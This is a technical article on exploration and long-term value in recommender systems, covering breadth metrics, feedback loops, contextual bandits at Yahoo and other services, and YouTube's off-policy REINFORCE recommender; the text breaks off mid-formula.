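# Exploration and Long-Term Value in Deployed Recommender Systems

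## How recommenders narrow consumption, and how breadth is measured

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user of a service, such as videos on YouTube, songs on Spotify or articles on a news page. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, basing its choices on what the user and people with similar histories did before. The service records whether users click, watch, skip or leave, and trains the next version of the system on that data. Systems trained this way tend to show people more of what they have already chosen.

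Platforms have tried to remedy narrow consumption through exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain, and by training the system for a user's long-term value instead of the next click. Companies mostly report the results as changes in use, and a rise in use can be mistaken for a widening of taste.

### From catalogue to screen

A large service cannot run its best model over every item at every visit. Google's teaching page *Recommendation systems overview* describes a common solution. Candidate generation first cuts the catalogue to a shortlist, which on YouTube means going from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Several generators may each nominate candidates. A second model then scores the shortlist. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) explains that in commercial systems this score is mostly a prediction of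 engagement, which includes clicks, watch time, likes, comments and similar behaviour. A last step arranges the page. On the Google platform studied in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), this step is called packing and also makes the page more varied.

Candidate generation and ranking can each limit breadth. An item that no generator nominates cannot be shown, however highly the ranking model would have scored it. A generator that nominates unfamiliar videos does little to broaden consumption if the ranker, trained on past engagement, puts them all at the bottom.

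The multistage design was still common in 2026, but it is no longer the only one that works at scale. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou tested a single generative model, which produces recommendations much as a language model produces words, on 5% of its traffic for a week. In *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), time spent in the app rose by 0.01% on the main feed and 0.06% on the lighter app's feed, so the single model matched the multistage pipeline. Adding a second model to choose among its outputs brought the gains to 0.54% and 1.24%. At Yandex Music, Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026), in *Gryphon-v2*, replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the later ranking stages with one model in a live test, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%.

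The Yandex model merges the stages, but it still learns which items to generate by training on items that the service had already shown and that users had received well.

### The feedback loop

A recommender, whatever its architecture, collects reactions only to the items it showed. For example, a listener might like jazz and folk equally and play half of the tracks she is offered in each genre. If, by accident of her early history, the service offers her 90 jazz tracks and 10 folk tracks, she will play 45 jazz tracks and 5 folk tracks. A model that learns from play counts will then estimate that she prefers jazz nine to one, and its next hundred offers will follow that ratio.

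Dividing plays by offers helps, because the rate is then one half for both. But the folk estimate is based on only ten offers. In about one case in six, she would by chance play three or fewer of them, and a system that always picks the higher estimate would then drop folk and gather no more evidence about it. Such a system corrects estimates that are too high, because it keeps showing the item and users keep turning it down, but it doesn't correct estimates that are too low, because it stops showing the item.

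In a feedback loop, a recommender learns from reactions to its own past recommendations and so repeats them. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) isolated this loop in a simulation of 100 users. They trained several kinds of recommender either once or at every time step. Repeated training used all the data so far, including choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Users grew more alike, and repeated training strengthened the effect. The benefit users got from their choices did not increase correspondingly. The simulation could measure this benefit because it assigned every item a true value for every user. A replication with the simulation tool *T-RECS* (2021) likewise found only mild convergence after a single training and much more after repeated training.

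Growing more alike, however, is a different thing from growing narrower, and everyday talk of "filter bubbles" runs the two together.

### Individual and aggregate breadth

Individual breadth is how varied one person's consumption is. It can be measured by the entropy H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each topic's share of what the person consumed. If cooking makes up 0.7 of a person's viewing and football, travel and chess make up 0.1 each, cooking contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each of the other topics contributes 0.23, for a total of 0.94.

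An entropy of 0.94 is hard to interpret, so it helps to take the exponential, e^H, which is the effective number of topics. Here it is about 2.6, which means her viewing is as varied as that of someone who divides their time equally among 2.6 topics. Four equal shares of 0.25 would give exactly 4, and a single topic would give 1.

Aggregate breadth applies the same formula to the consumption of all users pooled together. Two listeners are enough to separate the two measures.

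| What the two people hear | Effective topics, each person | Effective topics, both pooled |
|---|---|---|
| One hears only jazz, the other only metal | 1 | 2 |
| Both hear half jazz, half metal | 2 | 2 |
| Both hear only pop | 1 | 1 |

Each person's breadth doubles from the first row to the second, but aggregate breadth stays the same. From the first row to the third, aggregate breadth halves although neither person's breadth falls. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If four people who each listen to a different single genre all switch to half pop and half rock, individual breadth rises from 1 to 2 while aggregate breadth falls from 4 to 2.

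In the second row, the two listeners have become identical, yet together they hear as much variety as before. Differences between users therefore need their own measure. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) provides one by placing genres on a numerical scale. Diversity between users is the variance of people's average genre, and diversity within users is the average variance of what each person consumes. With jazz at 0 and metal at 1, the first row has a variance of 0.25 between people and none within them, and the second row has the reverse. The paper measures the filter bubble as diversity between users divided by diversity within users, so a bubble can weaken because individuals branch out or because everybody drifts toward the same hits. In the paper's simulations, recommenders based on past consumption weakened the bubble by making users more alike,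 while individual breadth hardly changed.

Recommenders do not narrow individual consumption in every simulation. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, modelled users who judge an unfamiliar item by its similarity to items they know. These users' consumption narrowed even without a recommender. Recommendations broadened each user's consumption but made users more alike in what they consumed.

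*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these studies and has the most realistic feedback loop. It started from real purchase histories on Amazon and listening histories on Last.fm, then simulated two further years in which eight recommenders were retrained every month. The simulations varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing alone, from 0 to 1. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly; on Amazon the effect was weak, and unclear for some recommenders. But individual diversity fell month by month at every adoption rate, so Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues call the apparent gain illusory.

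That conclusion seems too strong as a claim about what recommenders do. Diversity also fell at an adoption rate of 0, where nobody follows a recommendation. Part of the fall is built into the simulated users, who draw 40% of their options from the items they have consumed most when they choose alone. Only the comparison between adoption rates isolates the recommender's effect, and that effect on individual diversity is mostly positive.

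The collective results look worse for recommenders. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get equal consumption and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly everything. With one of the eight recommenders on Amazon, it rose from 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. On Last.fm it changed little. (At the level of one person the same coefficient needs care, because it covers only items that the person consumed at least once. Someone who plays a single song all year scores 0, exactly like someone who plays a hundred songs once each.)

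On this evidence, the claim that recommenders make users more alike has better support than the claim that they narrow what each user consumes, though even the first depends on the catalogue and the algorithm. All of the evidence comes from simulated users whose behaviour the researchers specified. In a field experiment with podcasts on Spotify, the breadth of each user's consumption and the variety across users also diverged.

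### Exploitation and exploration

A system exploits when it shows the items it currently predicts will do best. It explores when it shows items whose value is uncertain, even though their expected short-term results are worse. In the jazz and folk example, a system that only exploits after an unlucky start will keep playing jazz, while one that explores will play a few more folk tracks, some of which will waste the listener's time if she dislikes folk. Much of the theory concerns bandits, algorithms that repeatedly pick one of several options and learn only from the result of the option they picked.

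Exploration can reduce engagement enough that companies plan around it. In *Where to Explore*, Chen and Hegde (2025) worked on a television streaming service with more than 100 million monthly users, where people watch passively, expect something good at once and give the system few chances to correct itself. They therefore confined exploration to a dedicated row of the screen, at a scrolling depth where engagement was already low and a poor suggestion would displace little viewing.

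Exploration serves at least three purposes. It can improve the model by collecting data where there is little, in which case any benefit to users comes later, through better predictions. It can find new interests for a user, which this literature calls user exploration. It can also find an audience for a new or little-seen item, which is item exploration.

A recommendation can serve item exploration without serving user exploration, and vice versa. Showing a newly uploaded cello recital to someone who watches cello recitals every evening is item exploration, but it doesn't broaden the viewer's topics. If someone who has only ever watched football is shown a famous recital with fifty million views, that is user exploration of an item that already has wide exposure. A programme of item exploration may therefore succeed in spreading attention over more of the catalogue without changing any individual's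 mix of topics.

Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, drew a similar three-way division in the talk *Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021): user exploration; system exploration, which reduces uncertainty where feedback is sparse; and online exploration, which takes in users' reactions in real time. Online exploration is more about how quickly a system learns than about what it explores for. In the abstract of the talk's next version (2022), which has the same title, system exploration instead means bringing up new and rarely seen items within a user's known interests, which is close to item exploration. "Exploration" may therefore refer to quite different things in papers that report gains from it.

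Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) argue in *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* that recommenders need exploration for its own sake, not only to improve the model. In the older view, users put up with worse recommendations now so that the model can serve them better later. But if people enjoy discovering things, a well-chosen unfamiliar item is part of the service and need not be a worse recommendation. Whether they enjoy it is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what a platform counts as a good outcome.

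### Four things called long-term value

Three terms describe how a platform builds that choice into a system. The policy is the rule for choosing what to recommend, and it usually gives each item a probability based on the system's data about the user. The reward is the number that training tries to maximise, such as minutes watched. The horizon is how long after a recommendation the system still credits rewards to it.

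Suppose one video holds a viewer for ten minutes, after which she leaves, while another holds her for four and leads her to watch a further video for eight. A recommender that maximises minutes watched per recommendation would choose the first video, although the second produces a longer session, at twelve minutes rather than ten. If the second also makes her more likely to return tomorrow, the reward will reflect that only if the horizon is a day or more. Zhu (2021) notes in *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* that research has concentrated on the response to a single recommendation and overlooks what the user does afterwards. Policy-gradient training, which shifts a policy's probabilities toward recommendations that earned more reward, can account for this later behaviour.

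Extending a recommender's time horizon does not change what it is rewarded for, such as minutes of use. Papers use "long-term value" to mean at least four different goals. The shortest-term goal is more use later in the same session. The second is retention, meaning return visits. The third is stated satisfaction, which platforms get from surveys and, because few people answer them, estimate with models that predict the answers. The fourth is that the user spends her time in ways she would endorse on reflection.

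Use is weak evidence for the other three. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that a person may reply to a post out of anger or watch an addictive video out of temptation. Return visits filter out some of this, but *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) observes that people also come back from habit, compulsion or lack of an alternative. Satisfaction, as measured by surveys, is also only loosely linked to retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms said at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, while other models did not, depending on the wording of the question and the definition of retention. The review found no clear public evidence of whether such models predict retention. Some measures blend the goals,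 such as Su and colleagues' "satisfied daily active users", which combines coming to the service with predicted survey answers.

What people consume on a platform can differ from what they would want on reflection, even when the platform is only trying to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest hoped someone would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets value from some number of items and then wants to stop, but after each item the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability *p*.

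Suppose the reflective self wants five items on average and values each at 2, and that the time any item takes is worth 1 to her. An ideal session is then worth 5. Once she wants to stop, impulse adds *p*/(1 − *p*) further items on average, each of which gives her nothing and lowers the session's value by 1.

- At *p* = 0.5 the session lasts 6 items and is worth 4.
- At *p* = 0.8 it lasts 9 items and is worth 1.
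- At *p* = 0.9 it would last 14 items and be worth −4, so a user who foresees this never opens the app.

A platform that made its content steadily more tempting would see sessions grow longer and longer until users suddenly left. It would see the problem in return visits only very late, because the reflective self, which decides whether to visit, keeps coming back as long as the session is worth anything. The model leaves out habit, and if habit also influences that decision, return visits might not reveal the problem before users leave.

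### Shares against volume

None of the four goals is breadth, and pursuing any of the first three is likely to change how much people consume. This makes the simplest measures of breadth, such as the number of different videos watched, unreliable. If the viewer with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 goes from 10 videos a week to 20 and keeps the same mix of topics, the number of different videos she watches doubles, but her effective number of topics is still 2.6.

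Counting topics instead of videos does not solve the problem. Imagine a person who gives 81% of his viewing to one topic and 1% to each of nineteen others. Draw 10 videos from that mix and they will cover about 3 topics on average. Draw 100 and they will cover about 13. A dashboard would show his range of topics more than quadrupling, although his tastes, and the system's picture of them, had not moved at all. His true shares give an effective number of about 2.8 in both cases. (An estimate from a handful of videos will come out lower than that and creep upward as the history lengthens, so even this measure works best when the histories being compared are of similar length.)

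Barlacchi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving each simulated user as many items each day as the real person consumed, so only the shares can change. A live service can't control how much people consume, but it can compare shares directly or count topics per hundred videos instead of per month.

Volume and breadth can rise together. If the viewer of 10 videos keeps all of them and adds 5 on gardening, her volume rises by half and her effective number of topics rises from 2.6 to 3.5. So when a platform announces that exploration or long-term training led people to watch more topics, it matters whether the topics' shares of viewing changed or only the volume did.

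## Yahoo's news page: bandits that try uncertain articles

In 2009 the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, showed four news articles, one of them as the lead story with a large picture and a summary. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats the choice of lead story as a bandit problem in which each article is an option and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. The algorithm also uses information about the visitor, which makes it a contextual bandit.

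### A pool that changes within hours

Many recommenders suggest what people with similar histories liked, which works only if items stay available long enough to gather a history. Yahoo's articles were replaced too quickly for this method. *Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes the system Yahoo ran before the 2010 paper, in which editors kept 16 articles live at a time, each for six to eight hours. The team first tried to predict clicks from past data, using article categories, title keywords and visitors' characteristics. These models did badly because articles with identical features drew very different click rates, and the rates shifted during the day.

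Tracking each article's clicks directly and updating the estimates every five minutes worked better. A small random sample of visits, the "random bucket", received articles in rotation, regardless of how well each one was doing. Even this sample gave each article 300 to 400 views every five minutes. In the main system, all visitors in a five-minute window saw the same lead story, the one with the best current estimate.

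In a month of live testing, this approach raised the click rate by 30–60% over the editors' manual choices, mainly because more visitors clicked at all. Personalising the choice by age and sex produced no measurable further gain. The editors picked articles for mass appeal, so if one appealed especially to men, for example, the pool usually held another that both men and women preferred.

### Regret, and three ways to explore

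Regret measures the clicks an algorithm loses because it has to learn which article is best for each visitor. It is the expected number of clicks from always choosing the best article, minus the expected number the algorithm gets. If the best article for a visitor has a click rate of 5% and another has 4%, showing the weaker one adds 0.01 clicks to the regret.

Epsilon-greedy, the simplest way to explore, picks a random article with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated click rate. With those two articles and ε at 10%, a million visits include 100,000 random picks. Half of those show the weaker article, for a loss of 500 clicks. Another 500 are lost over the next million visits, because the algorithm keeps exploring at the same rate after it has identified the better article. Lowering ε over time avoids this.

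Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms direct exploration to where it is most informative. They add a margin to each article's estimate and pick the article with the highest total. The margin is wide for articles that have been shown only a few times, and it narrows with each showing. In the basic setting, with a fixed set of options and no user information, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, and no algorithm can achieve slower growth.

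LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, extends this idea to what the system knows about the visitor. It gives each article the score

x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

and shows the article with the highest score. Here x describes the visitor. At Yahoo it held six numbers: how strongly the visitor belonged to each of five clusters of users, and a constant 1. The weights θ, which the algorithm learns from clicks, turn x into a predicted click rate. The matrix A summarises the visitors who have already seen the article, so the square root is large when few of them resembled this one. An article can therefore be well known for one cluster and uncertain for another. The multiplier α sets how much the uncertainty counts.

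The arithmetic is easy to follow if x is only the constant 1, so the model treats all visitors the same. After an article has been shown n times, its uncertainty is 1/√(n + 1) and its predicted click rate is clicks divided by n + 1. With α at 0.2, two articles might compare as follows.

| | Well-known article | Little-shown article |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 9,999 | 99 |
| Clicks | 500 | 4 |
| Predicted click rate | 0.050 | 0.040 |
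| Uncertainty | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.052 | 0.060 |

LinUCB shows the second article, although its predicted click rate is lower. If visitors keep clicking on it 4% of the time, its score will fall below 0.052 after about 280 showings, and the algorithm will return to the first article. If the second article's true click rate is 6%, it will keep the lead position.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each article's possible click rates. It draws one value at random from each distribution and shows the article with the highest draw. If every rate was equally likely at the start, the draws for the often-shown article will mostly fall between 4.6% and 5.4%, while those for the little-shown article will mostly range from under 2% to nearly 10%. The little-shown article will have the higher draw and be shown about 43% of the time.

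This randomness helps when clicks reach the system late. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li simulated a changing pool of ten articles over a million rounds. With immediate feedback, regret was about 24,100 clicks for UCB and 9,100 for Thompson sampling. When feedback arrived only every 1,000 rounds, regret rose to about 226,000 and 59,000. Between updates, UCB keeps showing the same article, even a poor one, while Thompson sampling continues to vary its choices.

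### Replaying random traffic

A log of past visits contains the visitor's reaction only to the article that the old system displayed. To test a new algorithm on such a log, Li and colleagues used visits from a random bucket, where every article in the pool had the same chance of appearing. Their replay method runs the new algorithm on each visit in turn. If the algorithm chooses the article in the log, the visit counts toward the test and the algorithm learns from the reaction. Otherwise the method discards the visit.

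Because the logged articles were chosen at random, any article the algorithm picks is equally likely to match the log, so the retained visits are a fair sample of those it would have received live. But the method discards most of the data. With a pool of about 20 articles, only about one visit in 20 matches, which reduces the evaluation log from about 36 million visits, recorded in one week of May 2009, to some 1.8 million.

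Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) checked the method against live traffic in a follow-up paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. They replayed the choices of a system that was serving real visitors in the same ten days, and the replayed click rates closely matched the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day. Replay assumes that visits are independent, which wasn't quite true on Yahoo's page. People probably click less on a story they have already seen, and the live system repeated its top-ranked story far more often than the random bucket did. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of one article by one user as a single visit.

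That is a reasonable correction for comparing click rates, but the method is limited for questions about breadth. The users in the log had been seeing random articles, so replay can't show how they would have responded after a month of the new algorithm's choices.

### Where the extra clicks came from

The 2010 experiment split traffic into two buckets. The algorithm explored in the learning bucket. In the deployment bucket, which would be the larger one at Yahoo, the system always showed the article with the highest estimated click rate so far. The table gives click rates in the deployment bucket as multiples of the rate for random choice. The percentages compare each algorithm with the epsilon-greedy bandit that ignores user features.

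| Algorithm | Learning from all the data | Learning from 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no user features | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB, no user features | 1.594 (0%) | 1.354 (+9.7%) |
| Epsilon-greedy, user features | 1.769 (+10.8%) | 1.262 (+2.3%) |
| LinUCB, separate model per article | 1.795 (+12.5%) | 1.382 (+12.0%) |
| LinUCB, partly shared model | 1.730 (+8.4%) | 1.482 (+20.1%) |

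The 12.5% gain in the fourth row is the paper's headline result, but most of it comes from user features, since epsilon-greedy gains 10.8% with the same features. But with 1% of the data, better exploration alone adds 9.7%, while user features alone add 2.3%. The partly shared model does best with that little data because a click on one article also informs its estimates for others. Guided exploration therefore matters most when a service has many items and few reactions to each.

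UCB also loses fewer clicks to exploration. In the learning bucket, with all the data, epsilon-greedy without user features had a click rate of 1.326, about a sixth below its rate in deployment. The equivalent UCB algorithm's click rate was less than 2% below its rate in deployment.

The gain from user features is hard to reconcile with the earlier live test, in which personalisation added nothing, even when Agarwal and colleagues tried geography and past behaviour instead of age and sex. The pool of articles may have become more varied in the meantime, or the five clusters may have captured users' tastes better.

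### Why a bandit ends by concentrating

A standard bandit is only a limited remedy for the feedback loop. In the earlier jazz and folk example, it would give folk a second chance, but only to find out which genre gets more plays. It explores less as its uncertainty shrinks, and with a fixed pool of options it ends up recommending the more popular genre nearly all the time.

*Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a bandit that promotes new albums on a website. It soon finds the album with the highest click rate and keeps displaying it, even if others are almost as good. A personalised bandit can similarly learn which type of article a reader is most likely to read and then show her nothing else.

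Their alternative gives each item a share of exposure proportional to its merit, which the platform defines as an increasing function of expected reward. If merit is the click rate, two albums with rates of 5% and 4.9% get 50.5% and 49.5% of the showings. A standard bandit would eventually show only the first album, gaining one click in every 2,000 showings.

This protects artists, and so the breadth of listening across all users, better than it protects the variety of one person's listening. *Exposure-Aware Recommendation using Contextual Bandits* (2022) also acknowledges this limit for its own method.

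Yahoo's page didn't keep showing the same few articles, because its pool kept changing. Winning articles were gone within hours, and editors considered the mix of content when choosing replacements, so the variety over a week was largely their work. Li and colleagues measured only clicks, so their experiment can't show whether anyone began to read more widely.

### When exposure changes the taste

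The discussion so far has assumed that a visitor's tastes stay fixed while the algorithm learns them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose tastes change with what they are shown. Each user has an interest μ in each item, positive or negative, and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click raises μ by a fixed amount δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. An item with μ = 1 gets a click 73% of the time, so each showing raises interest by 0.46δ on average. At μ = −1, each showing lowers interest by the same average amount. Repeated exposure therefore turns a mild like or dislike into a strong one.

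The paper calls interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they started. It proves two conditions for an item that the system shows repeatedly.

- Weak degeneracy means that interest exceeds every bound at some time, though it may come back. Roughly, it is enough that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and of falling when below.
- Strong degeneracy means that interest goes to plus or minus infinity and stays away. For this, each step must also be limited in size, and the average step must point upward by at least some fixed amount when interest is very high, and downward when it is very low.

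Weak degeneracy is little evidence of narrowing. A viewer whose interest, when high, falls nine times out of ten and rises once would satisfy it, because a long enough run of rises eventually occurs. The strong condition is more informative, but it rests on the assumption that people never tire of anything. Other models that include satiation and habit can produce different results.

The simulations also contain a minor error. Jiang and colleagues draw δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and state that interest in every item goes to infinity, but by their formula this is true only if δ is positive. For the other half of the items, a click lowers interest, which then fluctuates around zero. The main results still hold because the recommenders settle on items whose appeal grows with exposure.

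Each simulated recommender showed one user five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. UCB, Thompson sampling and an "oracle" that knew the user's current interests all narrowed quickly to the five items that exposure reinforced most. The oracle changed the user's interests fastest and UCB slowest, but the end result was the same.

Uniformly random recommendation also moved interests to extremes, though much more slowly. This degeneracy involves little narrowing, because the user still sees all 100 items equally often and keeps clicking on dozens of them.

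The researchers also tested random exploration by adding noise to the oracle's scores. In this model, a little noise led to faster degeneration than none, because it let the system find items whose appeal grew faster than that of the initial favourites. As the noise increased further, degeneration slowed.

The other remedy was to keep adding items to the pool. A larger fixed pool only delayed degeneration for the bandits, because they took longer to explore it. When the pool gained five new items at every step, as many as the user saw, Thompson sampling stopped degenerating. Slower growth seemed to be enough for UCB, because it always tries unseen items first. But slower growth may only delay UCB's degeneration, since its curve was still rising slightly after 10,000 steps, and if new items arrive more slowly than the system fills slots, some items must fill more and more slots. The oracle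 degenerated at every rate of growth, so new items help only if the system shows them.

This remedy may be hard to apply even on news sites and video platforms, which add items constantly, because Jiang and colleagues use "item" for categories as well as single articles. If reading about football strengthens a taste for football in general, adding new football stories every hour would not prevent the drift, and the number of topics grows far more slowly than the number of articles. The model can't show whether this happens, since it treats items as independent of each other, and the researchers had no data on how real users' interests change.

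### Bandits over short menus

Several recent deployments use bandits to choose from a short list, as Yahoo did, but the options are no longer news stories that expire. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a large consumer marketplace that used LinUCB to pick one of five push messages. It sent 10% of messages at random and used that random slice for replay. In *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), a contextual bandit selects and orders the top seven recommendation modules on a large shopping site. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) reports on Dream11, a fantasy-sports service, which from May 2025 extended a bandit that personalised its list of contests to all users. The reward gave revenue twice the weight of either short-term engagement or retention. (For large video catalogues Google has used a neural linear bandit, which adds a LinUCB-style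 uncertainty to a neural network, and Spotify has adapted bandits to rewards that take weeks to arrive.)

Spotify's Home page is the recent case most relevant to breadth. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a bandit that chooses how to divide the page between music and podcasts, depending on the listener, the device and the time. It has been live since March 2025. The reward is 1 if the user streams anything from the page, and the system explores 1.5% of the time. Completely random mixes strayed too far from what people wanted, so the team got better results by drawing exploratory mixes from around each listener's past balance. Exploring this way sacrifices less engagement but stays close to existing habits.

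Compared with the older method, which matched the page to the listener's previous 90 days, the bandit raised total minutes streamed by 1.28% and the rate at which podcast recommendations led to a stream by 36.6%. The higher rate may reflect broader tastes, which would fit the increase in podcast consumption that Feijer and colleagues report, but it could also come from offering podcasts at better moments to people who already listen to them. The published results don't include how each listener divides their time between podcasts and music, which is needed to measure individual breadth.

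## YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube candidate generator trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward over a series of steps. YouTube has millions of videos to choose from, whereas Yahoo's bandits picked from a pool of about 20 articles. The generator also takes later viewing into account, because what a person watches now affects what they watch next, while Yahoo's bandits counted each click separately.

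Reinforcement learning had become known for its results in games and robotics, where a system can practise against itself or in a simulator. No simulator could imitate YouTube's viewers realistically, so a recommender there learns how people react to a video only by showing it to them. Most of its training data come from videos that earlier versions and other recommenders chose, and much of the paper is about correcting the resulting errors.

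### Viewing as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with many steps. Its main parts are as follows.

- The state *s* describes the user at the moment of the recommendation.
- The action *a* is the video that the system recommends.
- The reward r(*s*, *a*) is a number that reflects what the user then does. At YouTube it is zero if the user doesn't click.
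- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means, so the state has to contain everything relevant in the user's history.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The system credits each recommendation with a return, R, which is its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a viewer watches the recommended video for 5 minutes, the next for 10 and a third for 20, the first recommendation's return is 5 + 9 + 16.2 = 30.2.

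At YouTube, the state is a list of numbers that a recurrent neural network updates each time the user watches something. The network learns how much of the old list to keep and how much of the new video to add. It also uses the page, the device and the time as inputs. Videos that the user scrolled past leave the state unchanged, because Chen and colleagues assume that users hardly notice them.

Every video *a* also has its own list of numbers, v_a. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, s·v_a. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

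π(a|s) = exp(s·v_a / T) / Σ exp(s·v_b / T)

The sum runs over all videos *b*. The temperature T, normally 1, controls how strongly the policy favours high scores. If three videos score 2, 1 and 0, the top video has a probability of 67% and the bottom one 9%. At a temperature of 2, these become 51% and 19%. Because a sum over millions of videos takes too long, training estimates it from a sample, and the live system uses a fast search to find the highest-scoring videos.

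REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, adjusts such a policy by trial and error. After each recommendation, it changes the network's parameters in the direction R∇log π(a|s), which makes the recommended video more probable in proportion to the return R it earned. For a softmax, this raises the recommended video's score by R(1 − π) and lowers each other video's score by R times that other video's probability, with both changes multiplied by a small step size.

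Suppose the policy recommends videos A and B equally often, and viewers watch A for 10 minutes and B for 5. When A appears, its score rises by 10 × 0.5 = 5. When B appears, A's score falls by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. On average, A gains 1.25 per recommendation and B loses the same amount, so the policy shifts toward A even though both videos produce positive rewards.

### Learning from other systems' choices

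That calculation goes wrong if the data come from another policy. Suppose an older recommender showed A 10% of the time and B 90%. A's average change is then 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2.5 = −1.75. The feedback loop therefore occurs in the training rule too, pushing the better video down because viewers rarely had a chance to watch it.

YouTube couldn't avoid the problem by using only the new policy's own data, because its logs arrived several hours apart and the model went through many updates before the next version went live. Most of the logged recommendations also came from other candidate generators, many of them outside the team's control. So YouTube had to learn a new policy from data that other policies collected, which is called off-policy learning.

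The standard remedy is importance weighting, which gives each logged example the weight π/β, where β is the probability that the old system recommended the video. In the two-video case, A's weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 and B's is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A's average change becomes 0.1 × 5 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.56 × 2.5 = 1.25, the same as if the data had been collected under the new policy.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with ten items, numbered 1 to 10, where each item's reward equals its number. The old policy chose worse items more often, from item 1 with probability 10/55 down to item 10 with probability 1/55. Uncorrected training converges to choosing each item with probability proportional to its reward times its probability under the old policy. This gives items 1 and 10 the same 4.5% probability and makes items 5 and 6 the most likely. The average reward is 5.5, the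 same as picking at random. With importance weights, the policy learned to choose item 10 every time.

According to the paper, the corrected policy reaches this optimum regardless of how the data were collected. That holds only if the old policy showed each item worth learning about at least some of the time. If it had never shown item 10, there would have been no views of item 10 to reweight.

#### Estimating β

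The weight requires β, which YouTube had not recorded. Some of the recommenders behind the logs always chose the same video in the same situation, so their β would have been 0 or 1. The team instead trained a second softmax to predict which video the mixture of recommenders would show to a given user. If one recommender always shows video A to a certain kind of user and another always shows video B, the estimate reflects how often those users are shown each video.

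The two softmaxes share one representation of the user, but the researchers prevented the second from altering it. They trained the second on every recommended video, including those nobody clicked, because leaving those out would have biased the estimate. The main policy learns only from videos with a reward above zero.

#### Keeping the weights under control

Strictly, the weight for one recommendation should also cover the rest of the session, because the return includes later rewards, which depend on later recommendations. The exact formula multiplies π/β for the current step by the same ratio for every later step, and by the ratio of how often the two policies bring users to the current state. Over many steps, this product can become very large or very small. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of 20 recommendations, the product is over 3,000, and if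 it is two-thirds as likely, the product is 0.0003. A few sessions would then dominate the update.

Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current step, which they call a first-order approximation. The error is small as long as the new policy stays close to the old one. But the approximation matters for a system meant to plan ahead, because it credits a video with what viewers watched afterwards when the old recommenders chose the later videos. A video that would lead viewers to good videos only if the new policy made the later recommendations gets no credit for doing so.

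Even a single ratio can be very large when the new policy favours a video that the old one hardly showed, so the team capped it at e³, about 20. If the old recommenders gave a video a probability of 0.01% and the new policy gives it 1%, the ratio is 100, but training uses a weight of about 20. The cap stops one lucky view of an obscure video from changing the model too much, but it also undercorrects for the videos that the old system showed least. When the researchers raised the cap to e⁵, about 148, in a live test, view time fell by 0.52%. Two other methods of controlling the weights brought no further gain.

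### A page of videos instead of one

Importance weighting changes which item the policy favors, but the policy still puts nearly all its probability on that one item, as it did with item 10 in the simulation. This is the wrong target for a service that shows a page of videos, because the policy must also fill the rest of the page, and it barely distinguishes the second-best video from a bad one.

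Treating each possible page as a separate action would be hopeless, because the number of pages grows exponentially with their length. Chen and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions: a user interacts with at most one video on the page, and the return from a video doesn't depend on what else is there. They also suppose that the system fills the page by drawing K times from π and removing duplicates. A video with probability π then has the following chance of appearing at least once:

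q = 1 − (1 − π)^K

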